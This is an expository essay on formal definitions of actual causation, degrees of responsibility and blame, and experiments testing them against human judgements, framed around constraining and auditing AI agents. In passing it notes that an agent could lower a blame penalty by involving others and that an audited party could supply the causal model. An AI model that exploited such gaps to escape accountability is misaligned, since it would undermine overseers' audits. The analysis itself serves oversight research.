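# Can formal models of actual causation capture human blame well enough to constrain or audit AI agents?

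## What the formal definitions say and how their agreement with people is measured

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and an outcome it brought about, such as a dropped match and the forest fire it started. It is distinct from the general tendency of dropped matches to start fires. Computer scientists and philosophers have defined this relation mathematically and used the definitions to score how responsible an agent is for an outcome. The question is whether the definitions and scores agree with the blame people assign, and whether they agree closely enough to be used to govern AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals by taking their own actions with limited supervision.

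Before an AI agent acts, a constraint forbids or penalises some of its options, such as those that would leave it heavily responsible for a harm. After a harm, investigators need an audit criterion to decide which agent's conduct to fault. A formal definition is attractive for both uses because anyone who applies it to the same model of the case gets the same answer. But someone has to build that model, and much depends on how they do it.

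### One fire, two equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that specifies how its value depends on the others. The equations also determine what would follow if someone set a variable by hand. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of a forest fire with three variables, each equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not: L for a lightning strike, M for a lit match dropped by an arsonist, and F for the fire. Factors outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, determine L and M. Suppose all three events happened. In a dry forest, either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, so the equation is F = L or M. In a wet forest, the fire needs both, so the equation is F = L and M.

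The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. Setting L to 0 by hand means replacing whatever normally determines L with L = 0 and solving the remaining equations again. This may change F, but setting F to 0 leaves L unchanged, because putting out a fire does not undo the lightning.

Under the but-for test, which courts commonly use, an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the wet forest, the match and the lightning both pass the test because the fire needed both. In the dry forest, neither passes because either one would have started the fire alone. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes operate together and fewer would have been enough. An auditor who relied on the but-for test alone would have to clear the arsonist, since the lightning would have burned the dry forest anyway.

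### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed the repair from which most later work starts. It exists in an original, an updated and a modified version, and Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call it the most influential definition of actual cause in causal models, going by citations. In the modified version, an event (or several events taken together) is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

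1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if those variables keep the values they actually had and the event changes, the outcome no longer happens.
3. The event has no superfluous parts: no smaller portion of it meets the first two conditions.

If the set of other variables in the second condition is empty, the condition is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause in all three versions. Otherwise, it is a but-for test with certain true facts about the case held fixed. The third condition rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

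In the wet forest, the lightning and the match are each a cause. In the dry forest, changing either L or M while the other keeps its actual value leaves the forest burning. Only changing both prevents the fire, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts, so anyone comparing the definition with human answers has to decide whether to count parts of causes as causes.

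The original version also lets the analyst give the other variables values they did not actually have, provided the event still suffices for the outcome under those settings. In the dry forest, the analyst can therefore suppose that the lightning never struck. The fire then depends on the match, so the match is itself a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning.

That freedom can produce implausible causes. Halpern retells a case in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. Under the original version, A's loading is a cause of the death because the analyst may suppose that B fired and C did not. The updated version blocks this result with a stricter check. The modified version also avoids it, because B did not shoot and the analyst may not alter that fact.

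The versions also disagree in some cases where the amount each party contributes matters. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes on every version. If it takes 50, the original version makes each company a cause, while the modified one makes the two together the cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the modified version, since A's dumping was enough without B's. Under the original version, whether B is a cause depends on what A could have dumped. B is a cause if the model allows A some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if it allows A only 0 or 100. Halpern does not claim to know the right answer, and notes that, for legal purposes, one would usually want to count B as a contributor.

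The choice of variables can settle the arsonist's case in the dry forest. If we add variables for how the fire came about (by lightning alone, by the match alone, or by both), the match changes from part of a cause to a full cause under the modified version. This is because the model yields no fire when we remove the match and hold "lightning alone" at its actual value of 0. If we add only a variable for "match alone", so that the fire occurs if there is lightning or if the match acts alone, the lightning becomes the sole cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern regards this dependence on the choice of variables as a feature, because the variables express what the modeller cares about. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, argues more generally that disputes about causes are often disputes about which model fits the world, and that the formalism makes them explicit.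 That is fair, but it is less reassuring for an audit in which one of the parties under suspicion, or its developer, supplies the model.

No theorem can show that one version of the definition is correct. Halpern concedes this and aims instead to show that a definition is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) acknowledges that this family of definitions is influential but argues that none of them should serve as *the* definition of actual causality. Agreement with human judgement is one of the few outside checks on these definitions.

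### Degrees of responsibility and of blame

An event either is a cause or is not, but an auditor will usually want a measure of degree. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first published in 2004) builds on the original definition to define a degree of responsibility. An event that is not a cause scores 0, and a cause scores 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on that event.

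In the dry forest, the fire depends on the match only if the lightning is removed. That is one change, so N is 1 and the match scores 1/2. The lightning also scores 1/2, for the same reason. In the wet forest, the fire already depends on each event, so N is 0 and each scores 1. The wet-forest scores add up to 2, so the scores are not shares of a whole. A study that asks people to divide 100 points of blame among several agents therefore measures something different.

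In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) use a score that suits the modified definition. The score is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible total of the events in the cause plus the variables the analyst had to hold fixed. Both fires get the same scores as before. In the dry forest, the cause consists of two events and no variables need to be held fixed, so the score is 1/2. In the wet forest, each event is a separate cause and scores 1.

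The two counts can differ when the model includes more variables. In the dry forest example with all three variables for how the fire came about, holding "lightning alone" at its actual value makes the fire depend on the match without changing any fact. By Chockler and Halpern's count, N is therefore 0 and the match scores 1. Alechina and colleagues' count includes the variable held fixed, so the match still scores 1/2.

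Halpern calls the original formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, including one score that halves with each further change and another that weights some variables more heavily. Psychologists have tested which of these formulas resemble people's judgements, using groups of voters and players.

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. The degree of blame brings in what the agent believed. List the situations that the agent considered possible before acting, work out the degree of responsibility that the act would carry in each, and average them by the agent's own probabilities:

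degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Suppose the arsonist thinks three situations are equally likely: a dry forest with lightning on the way, a dry forest under a clear sky, and a wet forest under a clear sky. The match would score 1/2 in the first, 1 in the second, and 0 in the third, where there would be no fire. The degree of blame is the average of the three scores, 1/2, regardless of what the weather turns out to be.

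Responsibility and blame in this sense can differ greatly. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have degree 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

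In their other example, a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug without knowing its side effects, and the drug kills the patient. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what she believed, but high relative to what she should have known had she read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. The formula does not specify which set of beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have favoured the agent's actual beliefs before the act, the beliefs the agent ought to have had, and the beliefs the agent holds afterwards.

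A constraint can use only the beliefs from before the act, because no others exist yet, but an audit can use any of the three sets of beliefs. The audit may therefore reach a different figure from the one that guided the agent's choice.

Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" is narrower than ordinary blame because it leaves out intentions and alternative actions, which they say was by design. A later score, the degree of blameworthiness, adds how much of a burden it would have been for the agent to avoid the outcome, and some versions of the definition of cause use normality (how usual, permitted or proper an event is) to decide which alternatives count. Without either addition, the lightning and the arsonist in the dry forest have the same degree of responsibility, even though people don't blame lightning.

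### What the studies ask people

Psychological theories of blame start from that difference. In Kelly Shaver's model, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises it, people assessing a bad outcome first separate human agency from impersonal causes. They then ask whether the agent foresaw the outcome, intended it, and acted voluntarily or under coercion. Finally, a justification or an excuse may reduce the blame. The formal degree of blame represents foresight through the agent's probabilities, but it has no counterpart for intention, coercion or excuse.

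Experimenters also ask different questions. Some ask whether an agent caused the outcome, others how responsible or blameworthy the agent is, how much punishment is due, or how wrong the act was. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, showed how much the answers depend on the wording. His participants read short stories that independently varied whether the agent believed the act would do harm, whether the agent wanted it to, and whether harm followed. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she thinks the heat will burn the partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether the partner is burned or lets go in time. Each group of 160 people answered a single question on a seven-point scale. The table gives the percentage of the variation in average answers that each factor explained.

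| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Whether anyone got hurt had little effect on judgements of wrongness and permissibility, but a considerable effect on judgements of blame and punishment. The first condition of the Halpern-Pearl definition requires that the outcome happened, so a definition of actual cause is no help in judging the wrongness of an act that harmed no one. It can help with blame, though in these stories the agent's belief counted for more than twice as much as the harm. The exact percentages shouldn't be treated as constants, because they depend on how sharply the stories varied each factor, and a burned hand is a modest harm. But *Wrongness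 and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* also found that causality weighs more in judgements of blame than in judgements of wrongness.

Human judgments add a complication that no formal score can remove. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people infer more carelessness from the same conduct when they learn of a severe harm, and that this inference explains part of the effect of outcomes on blame. The beliefs that people ascribe to an agent therefore depend partly on the outcome, whereas the formal degree of blame takes those beliefs as given beforehand.

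Study design also affects how much blame depends on the outcome. In the experiments in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, the outcome strongly affected blame when each participant saw only the lucky or only the unlucky version of a case. The effect shrank by about half when the same participants saw both. Punishment stayed sensitive to the outcome either way. Some of the blame people assign for bad luck may be a bias that they correct once they can compare. If so, a model could be tested against two human standards, blame assigned with or without a comparison, and an auditor who looks at a single incident is judging under the conditions that produce the less considered one.

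The same people judging the same case give different answers depending on whether they are asked about cause, blame or counterfactual dependence. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked each participant several questions, all on scales from 0 to 100. In one version of their story, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the system does so. Participants rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62.2 as causes, a gap of about 20 points. They rated the user at 86.7 and the AI at 47.4 for blame, a gap of almost 40. Their ratings of how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution did not differ significantly between the user and the AI. That last question is a graded form of the but-for test, and it does not detect the difference between user and AI that is largest in the blame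 ratings.

### Three levels of agreement

A formal model can match people's judgments at three levels. The least demanding is matching their yes-or-no judgments about whether each agent is a cause or is to blame. The next is ranking the agents in the same order. The most demanding is matching magnitudes, so that people assign about twice as much blame to an agent with twice the score.

If the theft in Carro and Lagnado's hacking story needs both the user's instruction and the AI's execution, the case has the same structure as the wet forest, and the user and the AI each have degree of responsibility 1. This agrees with participants' judgments of who was a cause, since they gave both a substantial causal rating. But it doesn't match their ranking, because they put the user clearly above the AI and the model scores them equally. The model's values are also further from participants' ratings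 for blame than for cause.

Different uses require different levels of agreement with people. An audit that only sorts agents into those to investigate and those to clear needs only the first level. An audit that decides which agents to retrain or remove first needs the ranking. A constraint that subtracts a penalty for expected blame from an action's value needs approximate magnitudes, because the agent will weigh the penalty against what it stands to gain, and if the penalty is too small, it may take actions that people would condemn. A constraint that forbids every action above a threshold of expected blame needs accuracy only near that threshold.

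Researchers mostly report the correlation between the model's scores and people's average ratings across a set of cases. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when the scores plotted against the ratings lie exactly on a rising straight line. It ignores scale, so a model can reach 1 even if every score is half of what it should be. A more serious problem for an audit is that r can be high even when the model ranks the agents wrongly in every case, as the invented figures below show.

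| Case | Agent | Formal score | Average blame rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | A | 0.1 | 20 |
| Minor harm | B | 0.2 | 10 |
| Moderate harm | A | 0.5 | 60 |
| Moderate harm | B | 0.6 | 50 |
| Grave harm | A | 0.8 | 90 |
| Grave harm | B | 0.9 | 80 |

Across the six rows the correlation is high, at 0.94, yet in all three cases people blame A more and the model gives B the higher score. The large differences between minor and grave harms produce the correlation and outweigh the small differences between two agents in the same incident. An auditor always has to choose between two agents in the same incident.

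Something similar happens with real data. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* tested several models of causal judgement on a system with the structure of the dry forest, where either of two events was enough to produce the outcome. People rated causation, not blame. The paper reports that the best model correlated with their ratings at .64, well ahead of the next. That correlation alone does not reveal that the model missed one of the main patterns in the data: people rated one event as more of a cause when the *other* event became rarer.

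Correlations also cover only the cases that a model can score. *Causal Judgment in the Wild* compared models with people's judgements of how much individual states caused the result of the 2020 US presidential election. One model needed simulated elections in which Joe Biden lost both the state and the presidency, and there were very few of these for safe states such as New York. With one forecaster's simulations, the researchers could compute the model for only 12 of 26 states, so its correlation of .62 is based on those 12.

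*Plural Causes* fits its models to participants' mean answers, which is common practice, but a model can match the mean without matching any participant. If half the participants assign an agent no blame and the other half assign 100, the mean is 50, and a formal score of 1/2 matches it exactly. A more telling test for an audit would count how often the model and a person rank the same agent first in each incident.

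## A unanimous vote and a losing team, where no single act was decisive

In the dry forest, removing one other event was enough to make the fire depend on the match. In a group, many more events may have to change. Chockler and Halpern introduce their score with a committee of eleven that elects a candidate 11–0. No single vote made a difference, so by the but-for test nobody caused the result. For one member's vote to decide the result, five of the other ten would have to switch sides, leaving those ten split 5–5. N is therefore 5, and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is already pivotal, meaning that the outcome depends on that person's vote without any other vote changing. Each supporter scores 1, and the five opponents score 0. After a vote of 1001–0, each voter scores only 1/501.

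Under Halpern's modified definition, any six voters together are a cause of the 11–0 result, because they could have reversed it by all changing their votes. Each of the six is only part of that cause. Alechina and colleagues' count still gives the same scores, 1/6 after the 11–0 vote and 1 after the 6–5 vote.

The definitions disagree once there is an option that nobody took. Halpern considers a 17–2 vote for A over B, then adds a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. Under the original definition, the two people who voted for B become causes of A's victory. Suppose eight of A's supporters had voted for C, leaving A with nine votes and C with eight. If one of B's supporters then moved to C, A would only tie. Because eight other votes must change first, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of B's supporters a score of 1/9 for a result they voted against, while A's supporters score 1/8.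 Under the modified definition, B's supporters are not causes, because eight of A's voters could have reversed the result by themselves and anyone added to that coalition is superfluous. This is a good reason to prefer the modified definition for auditing software agents, which usually have many options that none of them takes.

A low score in a group does not mean the law would treat anyone leniently. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a shotgun at them. Any one of the wounds would have killed him. Each marksman scores 1/3, and the barrister's own act scores 1, because without it nobody would have fired. The inquest ruled that the marksmen had fired lawfully, so being a cause did not make them blameworthy. Lagnado and colleagues add that courts do not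 shorten a murder sentence merely because there were several killers, and they take this to support a score that lets several people be fully responsible at once. But in a case like the siege, the score falls with the number of shooters, from 1 for a lone marksman to 1/3 for each of three. Experiments are needed to establish whether ordinary judgements fall in the same way.

### Teams that lose together

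Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado ran an early test in 2010, using what they called the triangle game. Each participant was on a team with three hypothetical players, and all four had to quickly estimate how many triangles a complicated figure contained. The participant then rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. There were three rules for winning. Under the first, the players' errors had to add up to six or less. Under the second, every player had to be within two of the correct number. Under the third, at least one player had to be exactly right.

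When all four players had to succeed, a loss was overdetermined if several of them failed. Each player who failed received less blame when more changes were needed to make that player pivotal. When one success was enough to win, credit followed the same pattern. The degree of responsibility predicted the ratings better than the but-for test did.

The size of a player's error also mattered, even when it could not have affected the result. With a limit of two, a player who was off by four got more blame than one who was off by three, though both had failed. To represent this, a model must record the size of each error, not just success or failure, and the modeller then has to decide what counts as one change. In an example from Lagnado and colleagues, player A is off by three and a teammate, B, is off by either three or five. If one change turns a failure into a success, A scores 1/2 in both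 cases. If one change removes one point of error, B needs one change in the first case and three in the second, so A's score falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

A simpler explanation for the basic result is that people may have a fixed amount of blame to hand out, and so give each player less when more players share it. Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested this in 2012 with a game in which each player had to click on a moving dot a set number of times within a time limit. Participants tried the game and then, as outside observers, assigned blame to members of losing teams. The teams played under two rules. Under Rule 1, a team won if players C and D and at least one of A and B succeeded at the task. Under Rule 2, it won if D succeeded and so did either C or both A and B.

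Under Rule 1, A and B are substitutes because either can do the job, while A and C are complements because the team needs both kinds of contribution. Under Rule 2, B is A's complement and C is A's substitute. The formula gives A the following scores for the loss.

| Who failed | A's score under Rule 1 | A's score under Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Everyone except B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
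| Everyone except C | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Three players failed in each of the two lower rows, so an equal division of blame would give A the same amount in both. But under both rules, observers blamed A less when a substitute had succeeded than when a complement had. This is strong evidence that people take into account how contributions combine, as the formula does, and not only how many players failed.

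The formula did not predict one result of the same experiment. When everyone failed under Rule 1, all four players scored 1/3, but observers blamed C and D more than A and B. An auditor comparing agents after a single failure could easily encounter a tie like this. Zultan and colleagues proposed breaking it by counting the ways a player could have become pivotal. A becomes pivotal only if C and D both succeed, whereas C becomes pivotal if D succeeds along with either A or B.

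### How much seemed to depend on each player beforehand

Lagnado and colleagues later offered a broader explanation based on criticality, by which they mean how important each agent's contribution looks before anyone has acted. Computer scientists use the word differently, for votes that turn out to be pivotal. For example, Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, calls a voter critical once five others have switched. In the psychologists' sense, C and D were more critical than A and B because the team could not win without them.

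Their main illustration is the bystander who does not help. Suppose a victim is under attack, any one onlooker could stop it, and nobody does. Each onlooker is pivotal and therefore scores 1, whether there is one onlooker or fifty. Yet psychologists have long reported that people feel less responsible for helping when others are present. That finding is about how responsible the onlookers feel, so it doesn't establish that other people would blame them less.

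Lagnado and colleagues measured outsiders' judgements in a new experiment with 40 participants, again using the dot-clicking game. Participants first rated how critical player A was under various team rules, and later saw results and rated how responsible A was for them.

Criticality can be calculated as the probability that A's performance will decide the result. In a team of four where each teammate has an even chance of success, this probability is 1/8 whether the team needs one success or four. A's performance decides the result only if the other three all fail in the first case, or all succeed in the second. But participants saw a large difference in A's criticality between these teams. A simpler rule had a correlation of .97 with their ratings, compared with .62 for the probability calculation. The rule gives a criticality of 1 to any player the team cannot win without, and divides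 1 equally among players who can substitute for each other.

Both criticality and the formal score affected responsibility ratings. In one set of cases, the team's rule and A's criticality stayed the same. A's average rating was 48 when A's score was 1/3, 58 when it was 1/2, and 82 and 90 in two situations where A was pivotal. The but-for test would give A no responsibility in the first two situations. In another comparison, A's score was 1/2 both times, but the average rating was 25 when A was less critical and 66 when A was more critical. That 41-point gap is about as large as the full range of ratings in the first set.

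The two factors can also have opposite effects. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough to win, A was pivotal and scores 1. If all four had to succeed, A's three teammates would have to have succeeded for A's performance to matter, so A scores 1/4. Participants held A more responsible when all four had to succeed. The formal score ranks the two cases in the wrong order, so no rescaling of it could fix the error.

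Across all the cases, the score alone correlated with responsibility ratings at .77, and a weighted combination of score and criticality reached .90. The but-for test alone reached .74, but its predictions correlated with the score's at .97 in these cases, so the overall correlations barely distinguish the two. The argument for a graded score rests mainly on comparisons like the one between 48 and 58, and on the substitutes and complements. All of this evidence comes from games in which teammates wanted the same thing and knew the same things, so participants had no differences in intention or foresight to weigh.

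### Votes on fonts and on corporal punishment

Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) returned to committees in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* and tested the score on many more cases, varying how many votes a policy needed to pass, how each member voted and which party each belonged to.

In their first experiment, 40 participants looked at 27 votes by five-member committees and rated how important one member's vote was for the result. The formal score alone correlated with these ratings at .88. The number of members who had voted in line with the outcome correlated at only .54, but adding it to the score raised the fit to .92. It helps because participants distinguished between cases that the formula scores the same. For example, each vote is pivotal when a policy needs five votes and gets five, and so is the single vote when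 a policy needs one and gets one. The formula gives 1 in both cases, but participants rated the lone supporter's vote 22 points higher on a 100-point scale.

In the second experiment, 208 participants judged the responsibility of members of three- and five-person committees across 170 voting scenarios. The model also included how surprising each vote was, given the member's party and how the others had voted, on the theory that an unexpected vote reveals more about the person who cast it. The full model correlated with average responsibility judgments at .77, compared with .76 without surprise and .29 for surprise alone. However, the model predicted held-out answers better with surprise included.

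The weights in the fitted model are more informative than the correlation because they show that the number of contributors, added as a refinement, had roughly twice the effect of the formal score it was refining. Each additional member who voted the same way lowered a person's responsibility by nearly 6 points, so going from one such member to five lowered it by about 23. Raising the formal score from 1/5 to 1 added only about 11 points.

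The third experiment tested whether these findings carry over to moral questions. Of the 236 participants in the analysis, some judged responsibility for changing the font of all government documents to Arial, and others for bringing back corporal punishment in schools. A third group judged how wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. Raising the score from 0 to 1 corresponded to 38 extra points of responsibility for the font change. For corporal punishment it corresponded to 9 points, with an uncertainty interval from −6 to 23, so the data are compatible with no effect. For wrongness the effect was almost exactly zero. Participants rated the vote as very wrong, at 89 on average, however many others had joined in. The researchers had excluded people who did not consider corporal punishment bad, so the result applies to people who already disapproved of the policy.

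The formal score would be of little use for auditing harms if it stopped predicting judgments of responsibility whenever an outcome was morally bad. A fourth experiment gives some reassurance that it doesn't. Fifty participants each judged 24 policies, ranging from repainting government buildings to declaring that sexual abuse within marriage is not a crime. Every policy needed two votes and passed with two, three, four or five, which gives each supporter a score of 1, 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. Average responsibility judgments correlated with the score at .96, and Langenhoff and colleagues did not find the weaker effect they had predicted for bad policies. They suggest that the wording explains the difference from the third experiment, which asked how responsible a member was for *corporal punishment being introduced in schools*. The fourth asked about responsibility for *the policy passing*, which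 sounds more like a question about cause. If they are right, the score fits judgments of cause better than judgments of blame.

Judgments of wrongness again followed a separate pattern, correlating at −.18 with the formal score and at .96 with how bad participants considered the policy. People therefore hold a member of a large majority for a cruel law less responsible than a member of a narrow majority, but judge that person's vote to be just as wrong.

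The fourth experiment also shows that people reduce responsibility when others contribute, but by much less than the formula does. When two members voted to introduce corporal punishment, each scored 1 and received an average responsibility rating of 87. When all five voted, each scored 1/4 and received an average of 56 for barring people with disabilities from employment and 42 for a small tax on meat. If ratings fell in proportion to the score, 87 would drop to about 22. A penalty proportional to the score would therefore be too lenient on agents that act in large groups, and an agent could lower its penalty by bringing in others.

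Unlike most work in this area, the fourth experiment allowed a separate analysis of each participant. For 31 participants, their own ratings of a vote's importance best predicted their responsibility ratings, and for another 11, importance combined with surprise did. The pattern in the averages therefore holds for most individuals, although the analysis used participants' own importance ratings and not the formal score.

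### Two causes taken together

After a failure, an auditor may suspect a pair of agents rather than just one. Adding their individual scores has no basis in how people judge pairs. In *Plural Causes*, 356 participants watched a player draw a coloured ball from each of three urns, where the chances of drawing one were 5, 50 and 95 per cent. The player needed at least two coloured balls to win, so the case has the same structure as a 3–0 committee vote. Each draw scores 1/2, and under the modified definition any two draws together are a cause.

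Participants rated how far they agreed that the player had won *because of* each draw and each pair of draws. The 5 per cent and 95 per cent draws got similar ratings singly, but when each was paired with the 50 per cent draw, participants rated the pair with the 95 per cent draw clearly higher. If they judged pairs by adding or averaging the single ratings, the two pairs should have scored about the same. Participants also rated pairs higher than single draws overall, which fits the idea that the coalition is the cause, but the modified definition gives no reason to rate one pair above another.

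A second game, with 311 participants, is harder to reconcile with that definition. There were two purple balls and two orange ones, and drawing both balls of either colour won the game. The player drew all four. Participants rated the less likely ball of each colour highest individually, but they rated those two balls as a pair lower than either same-colour pair. On a nine-point scale, same-colour pairs averaged 7.02 and mixed pairs 4.90.

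In a model containing only the four draws and the result, the modified definition implies the opposite. Losing both purple balls would not have changed the result, because the orange ones would still have won. Only losing one ball of each colour would have changed it, so the mixed pairs are the causes. Participants seem to have favoured sets of events that were enough to produce the win, whereas the definition identifies sets whose absence would have prevented it. When the player drew four blanks and lost, participants rated the two kinds of pair about equally. These were judgements of cause in a game of chance, so people might well treat pairs of agents differently when assigning blame. Still, the ratings are a reason not to infer joint fault directly from the modified definition.

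### Which correction the score needs

The team experiments suggest a correction based on criticality and the committee experiments suggest one based on the number of contributors, but neither correction explains both sets of results. Four players failed in both teams, so the number of contributors cannot explain why people held a player more responsible when all four had to succeed than when one success was enough. Criticality makes the wrong prediction about the committees. A vote is indispensable when a policy needs all five and much less so when any one would do, but participants considered a lone supporter's vote more important.

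The reversal of the formal ranking may also depend on the setting. Among the 24 votes that appeared in both of Langenhoff and colleagues' first two experiments, participants assigned the least responsibility to a member of a committee that voted 5–0 against a policy needing all five votes. This vote has the same structure as a team task that everyone had to pass and everyone failed, and the formula gives each member a responsibility of 1/5. Participants assigned more responsibility to a member of a committee that unanimously rejected a policy needing only one vote, where the formula gives 1, so their ranking of the two cases matched the formula's. A plausible reason is that voting no is a legitimate choice, while a player who misses the target has let the team down.

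AI agents working on an assigned task look more like the players, which favours criticality as the correction for them. Lagnado and colleagues combine it with the score in a weighted average:

responsibility = constant + w × criticality + (1 − w) × formal score

When all four players fail, criticality is 1 and the score is 1/4 if everyone had to succeed, whereas criticality is 1/4 and the score is 1 if one success was enough. The formula therefore rates the two teams equally when w is 1/2, and it reproduces people's ranking only if criticality gets more than half the weight. Comparing agents from different failures thus depends on a weight that researchers have estimated from a small sample of people judging a game.

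Comparing players within one failure can be easier because it may not require an exact value for w. When everyone failed under Zultan and colleagues' first rule, the four players tied on the formal score, but C and D had a criticality of 1 and A and B had 1/2. With any positive weight on criticality, C and D get more blame than A and B, as they did from observers. An auditor could calculate the formal score and criticality from the rule and the record of who failed.

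## Two rocks and one bottle, where one cause gets in ahead of another

When a candidate wins by a landslide, every supporting vote still counts towards the total, but in cases of preemption, a backup act contributes nothing because another act produces the outcome first. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if hers had not. Philosophers generally say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not, and they expect any definition of actual cause to give that result.

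### Five variables, then three

The usual model has five variables, coded 1 or 0 as in the forest fire:

- ST: Suzy throws.
- BT: Billy throws.
- SH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle. SH = ST.
- BH: Billy's rock hits the bottle. BH = BT and not SH.
- BS: the bottle shatters. BS = SH or BH.

Both children threw, so ST = 1 and BT = 1. The equations then give SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. The table shows what happens when an analyst changes one throw, with and without holding BH at its actual value.

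| Change | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows apply the but-for test. The bottle shatters in both, so neither throw passes, and an auditor using that test would clear both children. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition also lets the analyst keep facts about what happened fixed, such as the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that fact fixed, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, so her throw is a cause.

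No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle when his throw is removed, and one hit is enough to break it. His throw is not part of a cause either. Removing both throws would save the bottle, but Suzy's throw is already a cause by itself, so Billy's does not need to be included.

Billy's degree of responsibility is therefore 0. Suzy's is 1 by Chockler and Halpern's count and 1/2 by Alechina and colleagues' count, which includes the variable held fixed.

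The result depends entirely on an asymmetry between two equations, since the equation for BH includes "and not SH" while the equation for SH does not mention Billy. Whoever wrote them had already decided that Suzy's rock arrived first, and the definition only adds that arriving first made it the cause.

If the modeller leaves out the hits, three variables remain, with the equation BS = ST or BT. This model has the same structure as the dry forest example, with the throws in place of the lightning and the match, so Suzy and Billy both score 1/2 and the model cannot distinguish them. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) gives an equation of the same form for a different story, in which both rocks strike the bottle at the same moment.

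The smaller model correctly predicts whether the bottle shatters for every combination of throwing and not throwing, so checking its predictions would not reveal that anything was missing. An investigator could easily end up with such a model. If the logs record the commands that two software agents sent and the resulting damage, but not which command took effect, the data support only this three-variable model. The innocent agent then gets half the maximum score.

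### An assassin, a railway switch and a surgeon

Billy's rock was already in the air when Suzy's hit the bottle. In early preemption, the cause stops the backup earlier. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, discusses such a story by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A trainee assassin shoots a victim dead, but a supervisor was standing by and would have fired if the trainee had lost their nerve. Beckers compares this with a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives exactly when and how it would have anyway.

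| | Trainee assassin | Railway switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The trainee shoots | The engineer flips the switch |
| Actual route to the outcome | The trainee's bullet strikes, if the trainee shoots | The train takes the right-hand track, if the engineer flips the switch |
| Alternative route | The supervisor shoots, if ready and the trainee does not shoot | The train takes the left-hand track, if the engineer does not flip the switch |
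| Outcome | The victim dies by either route | The train arrives by either route |

The two stories differ structurally only in the supervisor's readiness to shoot. If the modeller treats that as part of the background, the equations are identical, so the modified definition must give the same verdict on both acts. In each story, if we hold fixed that the alternative route was not used and remove the act, the outcome does not occur. So under this definition, the trainee's shot caused the death, and flipping the switch caused the train to arrive. Beckers notes that most philosophers accept the first verdict and reject the second.

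A likely reason is that one supposition is easier to take seriously than the other. It is easy to imagine that neither assassin fires. But if the engineer leaves the switch alone and the train still does not take the left-hand track, the train is on no track. A modeller can exclude this by using a single variable for the track, with the values "left" and "right". The train then arrives whatever the value, and flipping the switch is no longer a cause. According to Beckers, Halpern himself has offered two remedies. One is a different model of the switch, which again makes the verdict depend on the choice of variables. The other is a normality condition that restricts which alternatives count.

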